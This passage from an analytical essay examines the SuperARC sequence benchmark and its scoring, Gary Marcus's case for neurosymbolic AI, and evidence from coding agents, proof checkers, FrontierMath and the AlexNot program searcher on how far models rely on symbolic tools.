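None of the 26 was a frontier model, and all were given only strings of digits to continue. A model that does poorly at this task might still find the rule if it were asked for it and allowed to write and run code.

### SuperARC

SuperARC does ask for the rule. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, including Zenil, published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The scored version gives a model 100 short binary sequences and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. The researchers sort the answers into four classes. An answer can be wrong. It can be correct but simply copy the sequence, as a "print" command would. It can be correct but only list the positions of the 1s, which they call "ordinal". Or it can be correct in some other way, which they take as a sign that the model found a pattern. The score is

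$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

where ρ1, ρ2 and ρ3 are the shares of answers that found a pattern, listed positions and copied. Each δ measures how far the formulas in that class compress their sequences. For a single formula it is the hyperbolic tangent of the sequence's complexity divided by the formula's, with BDM supplying both complexities on a normalised scale. The researchers then take the harmonic mean over the class.

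Claude 3.5 found a pattern in 6 percent of the sequences, with δ1 = 0.449, and listed positions in 14 percent, with δ2 = 0.428. The other 80 percent of its answers were wrong. Its score is 0.06 × 0.449 + 0.14 × 0.428 / 10 = 0.0269 + 0.0060, or 0.033.

| System | Pattern found (%) | Positions listed (%) | Copied (%) | Wrong (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM (Zenil's method) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
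| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 80 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |

GPT-4.5 ranked first among the language models but found no patterns. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues stress that newer models often did worse than older ones, and infer that developers are improving their models' scores on human-centred tests while the models' algorithmic reasoning gets worse.

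Unlike the other scores, the perfect score in the first row was not measured. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that CTM/BDM "would achieve" it, and that the method excels "by design". The scoring formula would give 1.000 only if every answer found a pattern and the formulas in the answers were typically less than about a quarter as complex as their sequences. The researchers also claim that their approach can accurately predict a sequence of any complexity. This can't be true of random sequences, which are unpredictable by definition.

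BDM also measures the compression in the other entrants' answers, so Zenil's method is both being tested and part of the scoring. The researchers reply that BDM is most accurate on short sequences and that the models' failures are too broad to depend on fine differences in complexity. This is a good answer for the zeros, since checking whether a formula reproduces a sequence doesn't involve BDM. It is weaker for the compression factors, which rate the rules Claude 3.5 found as worse compression than copying. Claude's δ1 of 0.449 corresponds to formulas about twice as complex as the sequences they describe, while GPT-4o mini, which copied everything, got 0.762.

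For short sequences, a program that prints the sequence may in fact be the shortest one, because writing down a rule takes some minimum number of symbols and a short string may need fewer. Most strings have no shorter description anyway. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Some of the binary sequences in the SuperARC experiments are deliberately random, and for those "print" may be the best possible answer. The researchers penalise it because a copied sequence can't be continued, but a random sequence has no rule for continuing it. How much this affects the scores depends on the sequences' lengths, which the article's main text describes only as short.

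The pattern of scores also raises doubt about whether the test measured skill at finding rules. If it did, models should solve the easy sequences and fail the hard ones. Yet of the 28 language models in the full table, 22 gave the same class of answer to all 100 sequences: one always listed positions, six always copied and fifteen were always wrong. Such uniform results seem more likely to reflect differences in how the models interpreted the request, or in how the researchers processed the answers. GPT-5.2, for example, scored zero. Copying the sequences would have earned it more, and it is hard to believe that it could not copy a short string of 0s and 1s. The researchers found that the scores were stable when they resampled the sequences, but a model that fails all 100 will fail any selection from them.

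The prompts may have contributed. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues kept them as simple as possible to avoid giving the models hints, but acknowledged that wording matters a lot when models write code. In a related experiment, they asked ChatGPT to write code "to produce the sequence", without explanations or comments. A programmer given that instruction might well write code that just prints the sequence. Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of software, which shows how much a test's set-up can matter.

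The researchers also tried 90 sequences of integers, on which the models did much better. They left these out of the main scores because they thought the models were recalling formulas from their training data, which is a real risk with famous sequences such as the primes. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that excluding them treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. It also criticises SuperARC for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences that often allow more than one reasonable continuation. A model that recognises the Fibonacci numbers hasn't discovered them, but it does have a rule that yields the next term. The researchers could have prevented memorisation and still used integers by generating new sequences from rules they had just made up.

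The score also leaves out prediction, the step Zenil thinks matters most, which is odd for a test from his group. An answer counts as correct if it reproduces the digits the model has already seen. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues did test prediction of unseen digits, but only on three specialised forecasting models, not on the chatbots. The best of these, Lag-Llama, got 70 percent right on binary sequences that are unusually simple for their length as measured by BDM, while the other two barely reached 50 percent, the rate for guessing. The researchers could have withheld the last few digits of each sequence from the chatbots and run the chatbots' formulas to see what came next, which would have shown which chatbots had found a rule that held beyond the digits they were given.

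## Gary Marcus, and the dispute over whether today's AI is already hybrid

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to be combined with the older kind of AI that works with explicit symbols. Zenil reaches similar conclusions from the theory of computation, while Marcus starts from how children generalise. Zenil and colleagues do not cite Marcus in their 2026 paper, and Marcus does not mention Zenil in his essays on recent AI products, so any comparison has to draw on their separate writings.

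### Copying the last digit

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes a simple neural network that is trained to output whatever binary number it receives. Its training examples are all even numbers, such as 0010 and 1010. It then copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it outputs 1110.

Even binary numbers end in 0, so the network never receives a 1 as its last input. Training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. The connections from the last input therefore never change, and the last output learns to always give 0. A person sees at once that the rule for the other digits should apply to the last one too.

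The program f(x) = x avoids this problem because x is a variable that can stand for any number, including numbers nobody has tried. Marcus calls such instructions operations over variables. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that minds need them, as well as structured representations, which keep "horse rides astronaut" distinct from "astronaut rides horse", and separate records of individuals. Part of his evidence was a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants heard syllables in an ABB pattern, such as "la ta ta", and then recognised the pattern in new syllables.

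The copying failure is specific to one kind of network, though. Convolutional networks and transformers apply the same weights at every position, so what they learn about the first digit can carry over to the last. Marcus acknowledges that the result depends on the set-up, and he cites convolution as proof that built-in structure helps. The example supports that claim, but the structure that fixes the copying failure need not be symbolic.

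### Kettles and dry cleaning

Marcus's 2020 paper aims at "robust" AI, which would apply its knowledge as reliably as an ordinary adult does. He considers this a more modest goal than AGI and proposes four steps towards it:

1. Combine neural networks with operations over variables.
2. Give the system a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, which it learns with the help of built-in frameworks for time, space and causality.
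3. Add methods of reasoning that can use this knowledge.
4. Have the system build "cognitive models", which are running records of particular situations.

GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, illustrated what happens without the fourth step. Marcus told it that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaners and not yet picked them up, and asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house", having kept no record of where the clothes had gone.

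For the second step, Marcus and two colleagues wrote down general axioms about containers, for example that two objects cannot occupy the same space. A robot with enough of these axioms could work out how to use a kettle with a hidden spout, even though none mentions kettles. Marcus knew of no system that could learn such axioms. Writing them all by hand is not promising either. CYC, a project that began in 1984 to put common sense into logical form, took thousands of person-years, and most people who know of it consider it a failure.

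Current language models answer the dry-cleaning question easily without having been given axioms about clothes. Marcus had predicted that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2", so either today's systems contain such models or he was wrong. He had allowed for the first possibility, writing that if parts of a successful network turned out to correspond to variables and operations on them, symbol-manipulation would deserve part of the credit, whatever the designers had intended. If no parts did, it would be "a defeat for symbol-manipulation". Researchers can only find out by examining the inside of the network, but Marcus's condition for defeat is clearer than any Zenil offers.

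### Built in, or found by search

Marcus wants people to supply some of the symbols in advance, whereas Zenil would rather find them by searching through programs. Zenil's methods start from every program up to some length and include no facts about kettles or time. Marcus thinks starting from nothing is wildly inefficient, since prior knowledge narrows the search. The enormous amount of computation CTM needs supports his view. So does Zenil's experiment with 48 hidden rules, where the successful predictors had a list of the candidate rules, which is the sort of prior knowledge Marcus recommends. But CYC's history suggests that knowledge of everyday life is harder to write down than rules for strings of 0s and 1s.

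Marcus and Zenil are closer on understanding. Marcus writes that to understand something is largely "to infer a model of what it is" and to be able to say what might happen next. Zenil would add that the model should be shorter than the data, which Marcus doesn't require of his cognitive models. CYC's account of *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, lists what the characters know and intend at particular moments, much of which isn't stated in the text. The list makes the description of the play longer, but a program can reason from it.

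Both men also want causal models. Marcus would build in a framework for causality before learning begins, because he doubts that a system can extract one from statistics. The framework should support counterfactual reasoning, such as inferring that New York State might choose a new capital if Albany burned down. Zenil's perturbation method has no such framework. Neither approach has yet produced the everyday causal knowledge that Marcus describes.

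Marcus's main complaint about language models is that they are unreliable. Zenil's objection would apply even to a model that imitated human text perfectly, since training on its own output would give it no way to improve. Yet Zenil would accept a neural network that did everything itself, provided it built and tested mechanisms, while Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, suggests that leaving language models at the core of future systems "may be a mistake".

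### Who gets the credit for Claude Code

In the same essay, Marcus argues that the industry has adopted his approach without admitting it. Since 2023, OpenAI's Code Interpreter has let a language model write Python programs and run them. Python is a symbolic system, so Marcus counts the combination as neurosymbolic.

Marcus goes further about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. After its source code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, which reminded him of classical AI. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a May 2026 post, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. But line and branch counts are weak evidence, because any large program that handles files, permissions and errors has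 hundreds of branches, and by Marcus's own account every web browser is built on symbols.

Zenil's group makes a similar claim. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that developers are adopting symbolic approaches "often without acknowledgement or realisation". The abstract of Zenil and colleagues' 2026 paper describes Astra and Fable, Anthropic's leading public model, as "no longer purely statistical LLMs". The paper's own functional definition requires a system to use symbolic tools to build and test mechanisms, not just to have them. Fable and Astra may well do this when they write code and run it against tests, but the paper offers no evidence about how either one works.

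Advocates of scaling reply that the tools are simple and that the system's abilities come from the trained model. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. According to Scientific American, he has since told journalists that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

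The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how a model and a tool divide the work. The player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, never placing a larger ring on a smaller one. Eight rings take at least 255 moves. Marcus cites an Apple study in which models that had to solve the puzzle without code failed at eight rings, and another study in which models did much better once they could write code. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he reports that models for controlling robots also fail as the number of rings grows.

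The program that solves the puzzle is a few lines long. To move n rings, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest ring, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Python will carry out all 255 moves correctly, but it would also carry out a wrong procedure exactly as written. The procedure comes from the model, which may have learned it from the many published solutions. Marcus is therefore right that the model could not reliably execute the procedure, but the model did supply it, as the scaling advocates say.

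Python has also changed little since 2023, so it can't explain why the models that use it have improved so much. A coding agent doesn't need half a million lines of code around its model, either. In 2025 the team behind SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, released an agent with a core of about 100 lines. With a strong model, it solved roughly 65 percent of the tasks in the benchmark's verified set.

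Symbolic programs can also help during training. DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly with automatic rules that checked its answers to maths problems and ran its code against tests. Zenil would call these independent checks, while a scaling advocate would describe the same procedure as a way of turning computation into skill. A similar overlap had already appeared with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Marcus counts the search as symbolic, but Sutton's essay lists search, along with learning, as one of the general methods that work best.

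Zenil and colleagues tested whether later training brings open models closer to a program-weighted mixture. Their scale puts that mixture at 0 and the KT code at 1. The basic, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11, and a 30-billion-parameter model went from 0.14 to 0.20. Later training made little difference, but both models started so near 0 that they had little room to improve.

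Jones reports in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* that, in a 2025 survey, the vast majority of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. That result is hard to interpret if a network that runs a Python script no longer counts as "alone". Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neuro-symbolic AI a "broad church". A category broad enough to include nearly every commercial AI product can't explain why some of those products work better than others.

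### A proof and its checker

Mathematics makes it easier to tell the model's work from the tool's. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture says that, for certain systems of constraints, it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which some assignment of values meets almost all the constraints from one in which every assignment breaks almost all of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

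Lean did not invent the construction. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and it doesn't assess which steps are worth trying. If a model consults Lean while it works, the rejections can help it avoid mistakes, but readers can't tell from a formal version of a finished proof whether that happened. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, so people have to.

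The proof counts against the view that trained models can only rearrange familiar text. It fits Zenil's account, which requires this combination of a new structure and a check that the model does not control. But it does not help him much against the scaling advocates, because they never objected to proof checkers.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems with answers that a computer can check, separates the two jobs in another way. The grader checks only the final answer, so it gives no help while the model is working. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. By September 2026 they had reached 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year.

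Models can run Python during the test, so the scores don't measure neural networks alone. But a Python interpreter was also available in 2024, so most of the gain must have come from the models and their training, including any training against automatic checks. The gain is also hard to reconcile with Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' inference from SuperARC that newer models are getting worse at algorithmic reasoning.

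### A program searcher without a neural network

AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, comes close to combining Zenil's ideas with Marcus's. Case and Danger built it to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, with no neural network, to find programs that compress the examples well, as Zenil would advise. Pattern detectors guide the search using concepts such as movement and counting, which psychologists think nearly all humans share and which Marcus would recognise as a head start.

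It scored 13.33 percent on the public evaluation tasks, or 16 out of 120. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare the score with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, but those entries were tested on hidden tasks, while anyone can study the public ones.

They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with about 24 percent, and reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The tasks may not have been equally hard, so the difference is only a rough guide to what AlexNot added. Still, it suggests that program search finds some rules that a modest neural network misses.

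Large trained models do far better. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, though at a much higher cost per task. The contest requires entries to run on limited hardware, which rules such models out. Case and Danger do not propose a return to purely symbolic AI, and their results give little reason for one, but the results are a good argument for explicit search when computing power is limited.

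### What could prove Zenil wrong

Zenil asks for a counterexample in which a pure imitator keeps making verified discoveries without outside checks. No leading AI system fits that description, because developers train or run all of them with tests, proof checkers, human ratings or other outside signals. Such a system may never exist, since a developer who has a free proof checker gains nothing by leaving it out.

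Zenil and colleagues also suggest comparing self-training with verified mechanism search, using equal data and computing. Few scaling advocates would expect self-training to win, so a test that divided the two camps would need to give both systems the same outside checks. One system would spend its computing on training a larger network, and the other on an explicit search through programs. The paper describes a suitable setting, a family of environments whose appearance keeps changing while their underlying rules share reusable parts. Zenil should expect the program search to do better there, while Sutton should expect the larger network to win. AlexNot's results are relevant to this question only for small budgets.

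The two sides may also disagree about how much a model can improve by judging its own work. The proof that self-training brings no improvement applies only to exact imitation, but a model can also answer a question 101 times and train on the majority answer. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, so the model improves without any outside check. But if each attempt has a 60 percent chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time, and training reinforces the mistake.

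Using a second model as a judge would help only if its mistakes differed from the first model's. Zenil and colleagues examined the part of each open model's digit predictions that no mixture of their 177,591 programs could explain. The average correlation of this part was 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. They chose this test after an earlier one had found no family effect, so the result is only a hint that related models make similar mistakes.

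If Zenil is right, a system that relies on such judges will stop improving on the questions where they are confidently wrong, however large the models become. Anyone who expects scale alone to produce a reliable judge of new science must disagree. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on their own verdicts about experiments whose results the models have not seen, then comparing the verdicts with the results.
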